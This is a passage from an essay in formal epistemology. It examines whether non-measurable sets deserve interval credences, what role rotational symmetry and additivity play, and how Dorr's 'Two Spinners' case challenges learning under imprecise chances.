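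Isaacs and colleagues object to leaving non-measurable sets without credences. One such set may have bounds of 0.25 and 0.75 and another bounds of 0 and 0.0001. This difference matters for decisions, but a person who assigns no credence to either set loses it. They also say that a person who wants a credence in V "should not be doomed to failure". Leaving V without a credence affects other statements too. If a lamp lights exactly when the spinner stops in V, then "the lamp lights" cannot have a precise probability either, although it is an ordinary statement about a lamp. They argue that the problem remains even for someone who gives only a small positive credence to such a link.

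Another of their arguments starts from objective chance. According to David Lewis's principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to it. If the chance of V is an interval, it seems the person may adopt that interval as a credence. Dorr rejects this extension of Lewis's principle because it would block ordinary learning from observation.

By Fagin and Halpern's theorem, the lower ends of the proposed intervals form a belief function, and the upper ends are the corresponding plausibilities. But Isaacs and colleagues reject the usual reading of such intervals as summaries of a set of probability functions, on which a person's opinion resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a credal committee. They write that their imprecise credences are "nothing like sets of precise probabilities".

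The sphere gives Isaacs and colleagues a reason to reject the committee. No probability function that assigns a value to every set of points on the sphere treats all rotations alike, so every member of the committee would regard the emitter as biased. The committee as a whole can still treat all rotations alike. If it consists of all the finitely additive extensions of the usual measure, rotating one member's opinions gives those of another member, and the lowest and highest values for each set are its inner and outer measures. The committee therefore gives exactly the intervals that Isaacs and colleagues want, but no member believes that the emitter is fair.

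Using the outer measure as the upper credence needs a reason beyond symmetry, such as the link with chance. Dorr observes that a person could give V and each of its rational rotations a lower credence of 0 and an upper credence of, say, 1/2 without violating rotational symmetry or countable additivity.

### Equal intervals and additivity

The proposal runs into trouble if it treats two events with the same interval as equally probable. The trouble arises even in a small finite example that doesn't need the axiom of choice. A fair coin selects one of two boxes, and someone draws a ball from it. The first box holds balls of colours a and b, and the second holds balls of colours c and d, both in unknown proportions. The mass function puts 1/2 on {a, b} and 1/2 on {c, d}.

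| Event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 |
| a or b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c or b | 0 | 1 |

The events a and c have equal bounds, and neither overlaps b. But a ∪ b gets a probability of exactly 1/2, while c ∪ b gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. This violates comparative additivity, the principle that if Z overlaps neither X nor Y, then X and Y are equally probable exactly when X ∪ Z and Y ∪ Z are.

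A set of compatible probabilities does not have this problem. Some of its members assign a higher probability to a than to c, and others do the reverse, so the set does not imply that the two are equally probable. The matching bounds show only that the range of probabilities is the same for each.

Isaacs and colleagues could likewise deny that equal intervals make events equally probable. But they want the fairness of the spinner to mean that a set and its rotations have the same probability, and they intend the equal intervals to express this. Goodsell and Nebel remark that if having the same probability differed from being equally probable, probability would have to involve more than the intervals.

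The conflict is not peculiar to intervals. Goodsell and Nebel prove that on the sphere no way of comparing events can satisfy all of the following:

- Symmetry: every set of points is equally probable as each of its rotations.
- Additivity: the principle above, together with its counterpart for "more probable than".
- Non-triviality: the whole sphere is not equally probable as the empty set.

The proof uses Robinson's four sets. By symmetry, B and B ∪ C ∪ D are equally probable. Adding A to both makes A ∪ B and the whole sphere equally probable. Removing A ∪ B from both then makes the empty set and C ∪ D equally probable. By symmetry, C and A ∪ B ∪ C are also equally probable, and adding D to both makes C ∪ D and the whole sphere equally probable. The empty set and the whole sphere are therefore equally probable, which contradicts non-triviality.

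With inner-to-outer intervals, the proof breaks down when we add A. The sets B and B ∪ C ∪ D both have the interval from 0 to 1. Adding A to B gives A ∪ B, which still has that interval, because A ∪ B lies inside A ∪ B ∪ C, its complement lies inside B ∪ C ∪ D, and both of these larger sets have inner measure 0. Adding A to B ∪ C ∪ D gives the whole sphere, which has probability exactly 1. This is the same failure as with the two boxes.

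Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, obtains a similar result for the relation "at most as probable as", using a point chosen at random from a cube. The argument starts with a ball small enough for two copies to fit inside the cube. Moving the pieces of the ball does not change their probabilities, so by the Banach–Tarski theorem the point is as likely to lie in one ball as in the two copies together. By additivity, we can remove one ball from each side, which leaves a ball exactly as probable as the impossible event. A small cube inside that ball is then no more probable than the impossible event, and finitely many copies of the small cube fill the large one. The point would therefore be no more likely to lie in the large cube than the impossible event is to happen, although it is certain to lie there.

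Thong concludes that the interval proposal must violate either additivity or transitivity, the principle that if X is at most as probable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at most as probable as Z. Both are standard axioms, and there are arguments that violating either exposes a person to unfavourable bets. Thong also shows that a committee satisfies both if X counts as at most as probable as Y when it is so according to every member. But giving up transitivity would not let the interval proposal keep additivity, because Goodsell and Nebel do not assume transitivity in their proof. They count two events as equally probable when exactly the same events are more probable than each, and exactly the same events are less probable than each.

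So each way of treating the sphere has a cost:

| Treatment of the sphere | Covers every set | Makes all rotations equally probable | Keeps additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-to-outer intervals | yes | yes | no |
| Committee of all extensions | yes | no, though the bounds match | yes |
| One probability for every set | yes | no | yes |
| Gaps for non-measurable sets | no | yes, where it applies | yes, where it applies |

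Giving up additivity also weakens the original argument for intervals. Goodsell and Nebel point out that if probabilities need not be additive, a single number for each set can respect all rotations. That number could be the outer measure, the inner measure or the midpoint between them. The midpoint agrees with ordinary probability on measurable sets, and the midpoints of a set and its complement always sum to 1. It assigns 1/2 to each of A, B, C and D, for a total of 2, but someone who has abandoned additivity has no grounds to object to that total. One could still object that 1/2 misrepresents how little anyone knows about where the particle will land. But that is the familiar case for imprecise credences, which applies equally to the urn and does not need non-measurable sets.

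The failure of additivity would matter less if people's own judgements of probability were not additive. They would not be if people who make the usual choices in Ellsberg's puzzle always preferred the bet they thought more likely to win. Goodsell and Nebel think it more likely that these people have not judged whether red is more probable than blue, and prefer bets with known odds. This explains the choices at least as well, and does not require non-additive judgements.

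### Betting on the sphere

Goodsell and Nebel also object to symmetry because of its consequences for decisions. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if the particle lands in B, and another pays a dollar if it lands in B ∪ C ∪ D. Since one region is a rotation of the other, someone who regards the emitter as perfectly fair should value the tickets equally. But the second ticket pays whenever the first does and also if the particle lands in C or D, so it should be the better ticket unless landing in C or D is only as probable as the impossible event.

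Comparing a ticket on C with one on A ∪ B ∪ C leads to the same conclusion about A ∪ B. The particle is certain to land in either A ∪ B or C ∪ D, so these two events cannot both be as probable as the impossible event. Anyone who keeps symmetry must therefore sometimes refuse to prefer a ticket that pays whenever another does and may also pay when the other doesn't.

A defender of intervals might accept this. The interval for "C or D" runs from 0 to 1, so this event and the impossible event are not equally probable, but perhaps "C or D" is not more probable either. On that view, an extra chance of winning would improve a ticket only if it were definitely greater than zero.

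An argument by the philosopher Alexander Pruss makes this reply harder to defend. Suppose we choose an axis and a rotation about it by an irrational number of degrees. Starting from any point off the axis, repeated rotations forwards and backwards give an endless chain of points that never repeats. The axiom of choice lets us label one point in each chain 0, the next 1, the previous −1, and so on. Suppose a ticket pays 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ) dollars if the particle lands on a point labelled n. The payout is always between 0 and 1 dollar, and it rises along every chain. The ticket can pay any fixed amount if the particle lands on one of the two points on the axis.

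Suppose we rotate the payments so that each point now pays what the next point in its chain used to pay. The new ticket pays strictly more than the old one everywhere on the sphere except at the two points on the axis, where it pays the same. But it is only a rotated version of the old ticket, so symmetry implies that it is no better.

The increase has no positive minimum in this version, because payments below a dollar cannot keep rising by a fixed amount. If we drop that limit and let the ticket pay n dollars at a point labelled n (a loss if n is negative), the rotated ticket pays exactly one dollar more at every point off the axis. Unlimited payments cause other problems for decision theory, so a defender of symmetry could blame them for this result. The defender cannot do so in the limited version, and has to say that a gain at practically every point is not an improvement. Goodsell and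 Nebel conclude that symmetry is false, though Pruss does not.

### A weaker form of symmetry

A person could keep additivity and require less symmetry under rotation. Goodsell and Nebel consider a principle they call invariance, on which X is more probable than Y if and only if the same is true after we rotate both sets together. Invariance does not require a set and its rotation to be equally probable. The committee of all extensions satisfies it, because rotating every extension gives back the same committee.

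They regard this as a better starting point for an argument for imprecision because, given additivity, non-triviality and other modest assumptions, invariance implies that some events are not comparable in probability. Suppose all events were comparable, and that B were at least as probable as C. Some rotation turns C into A ∪ B ∪ C. Since B does not overlap C, the same rotation moves B into D, so D must be at least as probable as everything outside it. By another rotation, A must be at least as probable as everything outside it. Both conclusions can hold only if these comparisons are ties. The ties make B and C exactly as probable as the empty set, and rotating B and C into the larger sets makes the whole sphere exactly as probable as the empty set too, which violates non-triviality.

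Goodsell and Nebel still reject invariance, because it conflicts with simple judgements about what is likely. Divide the sphere into 1,000 equal segments and paint all but one of them red. It is likely that the particle will land on red. They also assume that no event and its complement are both likely, and that a likely event is always more probable than one that is not likely. From these assumptions they derive a contradiction:

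1. B is not likely. If it were, its complement would not be, so B would be more probable than A ∪ C ∪ D. Rotating both sets leads to the result that B is more probable than itself.
2. So red is more probable than B. By rotating both, red is more probable than B ∪ C ∪ D and therefore more probable than C. Another rotation makes red more probable than A ∪ B ∪ C.
3. Taking complements, D is more probable than the unpainted segment. So is B ∪ C ∪ D, which contains D, and rotating back shows the same of B.
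4. But the sphere has room for 1,000 rotated copies of B that do not overlap. Each is more probable than one segment, so together they are more probable than all 1,000 segments, which make up the whole sphere.

A committee can reject the argument's second step. The only reason the committee does not consider B likely is that its members disagree, with some giving B a probability near 0 and others a probability near 1. It does not follow that they all think red is more probable than B. The argument is therefore much stronger against someone who thinks B is definitely not likely than against someone who regards the matter as unsettled. This does little to help Isaacs and colleagues, who reject the committee.

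### Giving up the perfectly fair spinner

Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, gives up symmetry for a different reason. Suppose a lamp with a hidden random mechanism lights in 81 of 100 trials. Investigators would conclude that its chance of lighting is about 80%, because the result would be less likely if the chance were 70% and far less likely if it were 10%. If the lamp's lighting might have no chance at all, they would also have to consider that hypothesis, and nobody knows how likely the result would be under it. Hoek infers from the success of this method in science that every event has a precise chance.

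Hoek thinks interval chances do not solve the problem. The investigators would have to choose among intervals of 79% to 81%, 50% to 90% and 0% to 100%, with no clear account of what each predicts.

If every set of points has a chance and chances are countably additive, Vitali's argument shows that a perfectly fair spinner is impossible. Hoek finds this acceptable because real spinners always have some slight bias and our intuitions about rotations are unreliable. For example, rotating the set of points at 1, 2, 3, … radians by one radian removes the first point and adds no new ones.

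The assumption has a consequence for the continuum hypothesis, according to which no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this hypothesis. Stefan Banach and Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1929 that the hypothesis is false if a countably additive probability covers every set of points on a line and gives each single point probability 0. Hoek accepts the result and offers the success of scientific inference as evidence against the continuum hypothesis.

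Someone who wants only finite additivity can avoid this commitment, since a finitely additive extension to all sets always exists. But Hoek argues against chances that are only finitely additive. Suppose a shaman claims to draw positive whole numbers at random, with chance 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2, 1/16 for 3 and so on. These chances sum to only 1/2, so they violate countable additivity. A rival hypothesis doubles them all, which makes every possible draw twice as likely, so no result could favour the shaman's claim over the rival.

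The argument so far concerns chance, and credence may be different. Someone who knows that the spinner has a slight bias, but has no idea in which direction, seems to have no reason to think V more probable than a rotation of V. Dorr replies that symmetry is most persuasive between equally simple propositions, such as "more heads than tails" and "more tails than heads". If someone has painted the points of V white, "the spinner stops at a white point" is a simpler proposition than "the spinner stops exactly 17 9/44 degrees clockwise from a white point", so the two need not deserve equal credence. If nobody has marked the wheel, it is unclear how anyone could have a particular non-measurable set in mind.

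This shows that unequal credences in V and its rotations need not be irrational. It does not determine how unequal they should be. Dorr concedes that any particular number looks arbitrary, but points out that people form reasonable opinions every day without being able to derive the exact numbers from first principles.

### Leaving the sets without a credence

Li sees no need to assign anything to non-measurable sets. The argument relies on a 1970 theorem by Robert Solovay, who replaced the axiom of choice with the weaker axiom of dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the one before. If there is an inaccessible cardinal (an infinite size so large that the standard axioms cannot prove one exists), some model of the weaker theory has no non-measurable sets of real numbers. In that model, the usual measure on the spinner gives every set of points a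 probability, and rotating a set never changes its probability.

Solovay's theorem is strong evidence that nobody can construct a non-measurable set without a very powerful choice principle, though it does not prove that such sets are unreal. Li draws two conclusions from this. One is that a person could not test a hypothesis about V or use it to make a prediction. Even if we could measure the spinner's final position with infinite precision, we would not know whether that point belonged to V, because nothing specifies which points the choice picked. Real instruments report a range of positions, and all such ranges are measurable.

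The other conclusion is that set theory is only a tool for studying probability. Dependent choice is enough to prove most theorems of classical analysis, on which probability and statistics rest. Statisticians could work in Solovay's model without changing their practice, so Li treats non-measurable sets as a by-product of one choice of axioms. The philosopher John Norton complains that it is presumptuous to limit a theory of inference to what people can construct. Li replies that a theory of how we learn from evidence may reasonably ignore hypotheses that evidence has no bearing on.

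Li also answers the complaint that a person who wants a credence in V should be able to have one. Two features of a person's credences can each be acceptable alone but not together. For example, it may be reasonable to give 0.9 to the left half of the wheel or to the right half, but not to both. Similarly, a person may respect all rotations or have a precise credence in V, but doing both violates the axioms.

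A similar answer applies to the spreading of gaps. Under rotational symmetry, a person cannot have precise credences both in "the lamp lights" and in "the lamp lights exactly when the spinner stops in V". Isaacs and colleagues assume a credence in the second statement and conclude that the first can't have one. Li keeps a credence in the first and leaves the second without one. This does not mean treating the second as false, which would require a credence of 0.

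This is convincing for ordinary research, since no scientific theory connects a lamp with a non-measurable set. It is harder to accept in Dorr's version of the story, where God has built the device and explains how it works. The listener has excellent reason to believe the explanation, so it seems odd to keep a credence about the lamp by having no credence about what God said.

An interval would give that listener little practical help, though, if the set has bounds of 0 and 1. It would be more informative for a Vitali set whose points all lie in an arc covering one hundredth of the wheel, because the set's upper bound is at most 0.01. But even someone with no credence in that set knows that a ticket on it can win only if a ticket on the whole arc wins. The arc has a precise probability of 0.01, so that person already has a reason not to pay more than a cent for a ticket on the set that pays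 a dollar.

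## Learning when the evidence itself has no probability

God has built two spinners that look alike. Each has a lamp that lights when the pointer stops at certain points on the wheel. On the ordinary spinner, these points fill one third of the wheel, so the lamp has a 1/3 chance of lighting on each spin. On the strange spinner, they form a set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. God tosses a fair coin to decide which spinner to give a player and tells her that every spin is fair. She spins 30 times, and the lamp lights ten times.

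Dorr, who calls this case Two Spinners, thinks it is obvious that the player should now be more confident that she has the ordinary spinner, since ten is the most likely number of lit spins from that spinner. But if her credences match the chances in the way Isaacs and colleagues propose, no results can make her more confident of that.

### Matching credences to chances

Under David Lewis's principle, credences should match known chances. The proposal extends this to events whose chance is an interval, so that the lower credence should equal the lower chance and the upper credence the upper chance. To defend interval credences, Isaacs and colleagues need to claim only that following this extended principle is always rationally permissible. Two Spinners is meant to be a counterexample, a case where following it is irrational.

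We first need the chances of whole sequences of results. Dorr takes "completely fair" to mean that, for any number of spins, the lower and upper chances of any set of possible stopping points are its inner and outer measures. If we choose one region of the wheel for each spin, the inner measure of the combination is the product of the regions' inner measures, and its outer measure is the product of their outer measures. On the strange spinner, the lit points and the unlit points each have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, so every sequence of results has lower chance 0 and upper chance 1.

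Suppose the player makes n spins and the lamp stays off on m of them. The chance that the ordinary spinner gives exactly this sequence is

p = (1/3)ⁿ⁻ᵐ × (2/3)ᵐ = 2ᵐ/3ⁿ.

Before the first spin, her credence in "ordinary spinner, and this sequence" is exactly p/2. Her credence in "strange spinner, and this sequence" has bounds of 0 and 1/2. Her credence in the ordinary spinner, given the sequence, is lowest when the strange spinner contributes the full 1/2:

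(p/2) / (p/2 + 1/2) = 2ᵐ / (2ᵐ + 3ⁿ).

It is highest when the strange spinner contributes 0, which gives an upper credence of 1.

With 30 spins and 20 of them unlit, the lower credence is 2²⁰/(2²⁰ + 3³⁰), or about 5 in a billion. In Dorr's sequence, the lamp lights on the first spin, which reduces the lower credence from 1/2 to 1/4, and stays off on the second, which reduces it to 2/11. Since 2ᵐ is always smaller than 3ⁿ, the lower credence never returns to 1/2, and it approaches 0 as the spins continue.

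Two further assumptions turn this into an objection. The first is that when people learn something, they adopt the lower and upper credences they previously had conditional on it. The second is that when someone becomes more confident of a claim, their lower credence in it does not fall. Together they imply that the player cannot become more confident that she has the ordinary spinner, whatever the lamp does.

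The player's credence dilates, as in Roger White's example of the painted coin. White objected that a person could foresee the widening before the toss. Dorr finds Isaacs and colleagues' reply to White convincing, but objects that the lower credence goes down here when it should go up.

### The three rules on the same spins

Fagin–Halpern conditioning gives the lower credence. If A is "ordinary spinner" and B is the observed sequence, then Bel(A ∩ B) is p/2 and Pl(not-A ∩ B) is 1/2, and putting these values into the rule's formula gives the same fraction.

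Dorr derives it without mentioning the rule, from inequalities such as

Lower(A and B) ≥ Lower(A given B) × Lower(B),

which he attributes to all existing formal treatments of imprecise conditional probability. Dempster's rule is an exception. In the urn with 30 red balls, it gives "yellow" a lower bound of 0.7 given "not blue", and "not blue" has a lower bound of 0.3. The inequality would then require "yellow" to have a lower bound of at least 0.21, but its lower bound is 0. The geometric rule breaks the corresponding inequality for upper bounds. An advocate of either rule could therefore reject the derivation, so it is worth calculating what those rules give. Dorr does not make this comparison, and the figures for the two rules are a new calculation.

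The ordinary spinner contributes one focal set for each possible sequence, and the mass of each set is half that sequence's chance. The strange spinner contributes a single focal set of mass 1/2, which contains "strange spinner" paired with every possible sequence. None of that mass can go to a smaller set of sequences, because each sequence left out has an upper chance of 1.

Dempster's conditioning restricts the large set to the observed sequence and leaves its mass at 1/2. The credence in the ordinary spinner is then exactly p/(1 + p), the Fagin–Halpern lower bound. The geometric rule discards the large set because it lies partly outside the evidence, so only the ordinary spinner remains.

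| Credence in the ordinary spinner | Fagin–Halpern | Dempster | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After one lit spin | 1/4 to 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| After one unlit spin | 2/5 to 1 | 2/5 | 1 |
| After 30 spins, ten of them lit | 5 in a billion to 1 | 5 in a billion | 1 |
| After 30 unlit spins | 5 in a million to 1 | 5 in a million | 1 |

Dempster's rule treats the strange spinner as if it had been certain to produce whatever sequence came up. This assumption changes with the result, as it does for the jailer in the three prisoners problem, and the player can tell before the first spin that her credence in having the ordinary spinner will fall. Under the geometric rule, which assumes that the strange spinner could not have produced the sequence, she becomes certain after one spin that she has the ordinary spinner. She stays certain even if the lamp lights 30 times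 in a row, which has a chance of about 5 in a quadrillion with the ordinary spinner.

Changing the rule does not solve the player's problem. Dempster's rule gives her a very precise but wrong answer, and the geometric rule gives her roughly the answer Dorr wants, but for a reason unrelated to the ten lit spins. A Bayesian could do better by assuming that the strange spinner's lamp has a fixed chance of lighting and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, though God's description of the spinner does not include that assumption. Ten lit spins out of 30 would then raise the probability of the ordinary spinner from 0.5 to about 0.83.

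### Is lower credence just inner measure?

Someone might defend the wide bounds by defining a person's lower and upper credences in A as its inner and outer measures, calculated from their precise credences in propositions that entail A and propositions that A entails. Dorr calls this the inner–outer analysis. It would make lower and upper credences much less mysterious. Explanations of imprecise credence in the literature differ so much that Dorr admits to not understanding what it is supposed to be.

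He nevertheless doubts this analysis. It implies that anyone with a credence in one necessary truth and one impossibility has a lower and an upper credence in every proposition, including those they have never considered. It also implies that if someone's precise credences take only finitely many values, their lower and upper credences can take only those values. Suppose a person's only precise credences are the 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 that the urn supports, and they then learn that at most 50 of the 100 balls are blue. An upper credence of 0.5 in "blue" would then be natural, but the analysis allows it only if they also acquire a precise credence of 0.5 in something that "blue" entails.

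The analysis also makes every person's lower credences a belief function, by Fagin and Halpern's theorem. Dorr cites Peter Walley's argument that rational lower credences need not satisfy the inclusion–exclusion inequalities that belief functions satisfy. The two coins known to be fair but linked in an unknown way show why one might agree with Walley.

The definition in terms of entailment does not extend in any obvious way to conditional credences. Enrique Ruspini's equivalent definition, in terms of coherent extensions of the person's precise credences, does, because we can condition each extension before taking the bounds. This leads back to Fagin–Halpern conditioning and the player's 5 in a billion. Dorr finds the inner–outer analysis more plausible for chance than for credence, but his argument does not depend on it for either.

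### Ways to avoid the result

In conversation, many people respond to Two Spinners by disputing the chances. They suggest that successive spins of the strange spinner are independent trials with the same unknown chance of lighting the lamp. "Lit, then unlit" would then have an upper chance of 1/4 instead of 1. It would reach 1/4 when each spin has a 1/2 chance of lighting the lamp.

This undermines the symmetry that motivated interval chances. Some sets V of inner measure 0 and outer measure 1 can be rotated into a set W that does not overlap V. Suppose V is the set of lit points. On the suggested reading, "first spin in V, second spin outside V" has an upper chance of 1/4. But "first spin in V, second spin outside W" has an upper chance of 1, because V lies outside W, so a probability function that gives V probability 1 also gives probability 1 to landing outside W. The two events differ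 only in the mark from which we measure the second spin. The first spin does not affect the second, so Dorr sees no reason why we must measure both from the same mark.

He also changes the story so that God supplies a different strange spinner for each spin if the coin selects the strange option. A point on the second spinner might be lit exactly when the corresponding point on the first is not. Nothing then justifies treating the spins as repeated trials with one fixed chance, but it still seems that ten lit spins out of 30 should favour the ordinary spinner.

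Even on the suggested reading, the lower credence can never rise above 1/2, because some fixed chance always fits the results at least as well as 1/3 does. After 29 spins of Dorr's sequence, ten of them lit, the best-fitting fixed chance is 10/29, which fits slightly better than 1/3. The player's lower credence in the ordinary spinner is then about 0.498, which is far less dramatic than 5 in a billion. After the thirtieth spin, the best-fitting chance is exactly 1/3, and the lower credence returns to its starting value of 1/2. The assumption about confidence rules out an increase after 29 spins but not after 30.

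Another response is to deny that a drop in lower credence prevents someone from becoming more confident. Some philosophers who connect imprecise credence with vagueness hold that a person is determinately more confident of one claim than another only if every probability function in the person's set agrees, and that "more confident" may apply in a looser sense when the functions disagree. But the player seems to be determinately more confident that she has the ordinary spinner, and the argument works equally well with "determinately" added. Dorr argues that if lower credence does not constrain even determinate confidence, the theory of imprecise credence no longer helps with the questions Bayesians wanted to answer, such as which observations should make us more confident of a hypothesis.

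Defining lower credence as the player's highest buying price would separate it from confidence, but the result would look no better. After the 30 spins, it seems reasonable for her to pay well over 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she has the ordinary spinner. Under this definition, she would refuse to pay even a thousandth of a cent for it.

A more technical solution is to change the rule for learning from evidence. Nic Wilson, Marco Cattaneo and Seamus Bradley have proposed first discarding the probability functions that gave the evidence especially low values, then conditioning the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a possible remedy for cases where conditioning a whole set of probabilities produces no learning, though it notes that the details need more work.

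In Two Spinners, discarding the functions that gave the sequence a low probability makes matters worse. Every function gives "ordinary spinner, and this sequence" the same probability, p/2, so the functions that gave the sequence the highest probability are the ones on which the strange spinner was most likely to produce it. These functions give the ordinary spinner the lowest conditional probability. Dorr concludes that discarding poor predictors lowers the player's upper credence in the ordinary spinner and leaves her lower credence unchanged. For example, if she keeps every function that gave the sequence at least half of the highest probability, her upper credence drops from 1 to about 10 in a billion. If she keeps only the functions that gave it the highest probability, she is using maximum-likelihood updating, which for belief functions is Dempster's conditioning.

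Somebody may still find a better way to update, but Dorr argues against this from a simple idea about evidence. If two hypotheses both entail what we have learnt, learning it does not help us choose between them. The hypotheses "ordinary spinner, and this sequence" and "strange spinner, and this sequence" both entail the sequence, so observing it should not change how they compare. The player's credences after the spins must then equal her earlier credences conditional on the sequence, which is the assumption the new method was supposed to replace.

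### Accepting that nothing can be learnt

The player could accept that 30 spins give her no reason to be more confident, but the same reasoning applies to any physical process that might have interval chances, not only to the unusual case of a wheel with a non-measurable set of lit points. Dorr's example is the decay of free neutrons. Physicists believe that a free neutron has a chance of about one half of decaying within 611 seconds. A rival hypothesis says that its lower chance of decaying in any finite period is 0 and its upper chance is 1. If someone gives the rival any credence, however small, each observation reduces their lower credence in the standard view. With enough observations, they cannot be more confident of any precise hypothesis about neutrons than they were before the first experiment.

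To show how fast this happens, Dorr remarks that even if a player starts with credence 0.9999999 in the ordinary spinner, any series of 30 observations will bring the player's lower credence in it below 1/3. The sequence in the story does reduce it to about 0.048, but some other series leave it above 1/3. If the lamp never lights, for example, the lower credence after 30 spins is still about 0.98. It falls below 1/3 only if the lamp stays off on 23 or fewer of the spins, and the ordinary spinner has about an 8% chance of leaving it off on more. The error affects only how fast the lower credence falls, because after 42 spins it is below 1/3 whatever the results.

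Dorr modelled Two Spinners on a case that James Joyce, a defender of imprecise credences, discussed in 2010. In Joyce's case, somebody hands you one of two coins, chosen at random. One is fair, and you know nothing about the bias of the other. Joyce was sympathetic to the view that your set of probabilities should include every possible bias for the second coin. No series of tosses can then raise your lower credence that you have the fair coin, because for any series there is some bias that fits it at least as well as 1/2 does.

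Joyce accepts this and suggests that people may act as if their set of probabilities were smaller than it is. Dorr replies that permission is not enough for Two Spinners, where the player should become more confident. A theory would have to require some ways of shrinking the set and forbid others, such as acting as if the strange spinner had been bound to produce the observed sequence. Dorr sees no basis for such a theory. It also would not be enough for physicists to act as if they were confident about neutrons, since they want to find out what neutrons are like.

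The difficulty arises even with a single coin of unknown bias. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a person whose credence in heads on the next toss covers everything between 0 and 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it still does, because for every value in that range, some prior in the person's set gives that value after updating on the tosses. Joyce defended this too, arguing that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about what the data would show.

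For those who disagree, Joyce suggested excluding priors that rule out whole ranges of biases, and requiring the initial credence in heads to lie within limits such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that this does not work. The proof uses beta distributions, a family of priors with two positive parameters, α and β. Before any tosses, such a prior gives heads a probability of α/(α + β). After y heads in n tosses, it gives

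(α + y) / (α + β + n).

If α is 900 and β is 5,100, the probability of heads starts at 0.15, which is within the limits, and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses raise it only to 0.2. With larger parameters, the same tosses change the probability even less, so for every value between 0.1 and 0.9, some permitted prior gives heads that probability after the tosses.

Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of α to β would make learning possible. But the ratio determines only where a prior starts, so the set would still contain stubborn priors. Limiting α + β would work. If no prior in the set has a sum above 100, the 1,000 tosses bring them all to between about 0.45 and 0.55. But nothing the person knows about the coin supports a limit of 100 rather than 1,000, and Joyce had turned to sets of probabilities to avoid going beyond the evidence. Vallinder argues that someone who strictly follows that policy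 has to begin with the widest possible credence in every contingent proposition, so the failure to learn extends far beyond coins. On this argument, the choice of starting set must be largely subjective, which gives up much of the advantage that imprecise credences seemed to have over precise ones.

### A weaker link between chance and credence

Dorr wants to keep Lewis's principle for precise chances and agrees that it needs to be extended in some way to imprecise ones. If an event has a lower chance of 0.49 and an upper chance of 0.51, knowing this should constrain credence much as knowing that the chance is 0.5 would. The proposed extension replaces the principle's equalities with inequalities. A person who knows the bounds on the chance should have a lower credence no smaller than the lower chance and an upper credence no greater than the upper chance.

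When the chance is precise, the two bounds are equal and the principle reduces to Lewis's. When the chance is an interval, the person's credence must lie within that interval, but it can be a narrower interval or a single number. For the strange spinner, the principle allows any credence from 0 to 1. The weaker principle therefore avoids the problem in Two Spinners, but it cannot be used to show that interval credences are ever rational.

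A defender of intervals could compromise with, for example, a lower credence of 0 and an upper credence of 1/2 that the strange spinner's lamp will light. Dorr answers by changing the ordinary spinner so that its chance of lighting lies strictly between these bounds, which again drives the lower credence in the ordinary spinner towards 0. Even a narrow interval has this effect. Suppose the strange set has inner measure 0.3 and outer measure 0.4, the ordinary spinner's chance of lighting is still 1/3, and the player's credences match the chances. After 30 spins with ten lit, her credence in the ordinary spinner ranges from about 0.06 to 0.96. With more spins, the lower bound approaches 0.

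The player therefore needs a credence about the strange spinner but has no obvious way to choose it. Dorr suggests working backwards from judgements about evidence. Suppose she starts at even odds and thinks that the 30 spins should make her 80% confident of the ordinary spinner, which is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes's theorem then implies that her credence in that sequence, given the strange spinner, was a quarter of the ordinary spinner's chance of producing it, or about 1.3 in a billion. Her judgements about other imagined sequences would fix other credences. Such judgements are rough, and people often have none, but Dorr thinks the same is true of ordinary induction, where we favour simpler hypotheses without being able to say exactly how much.
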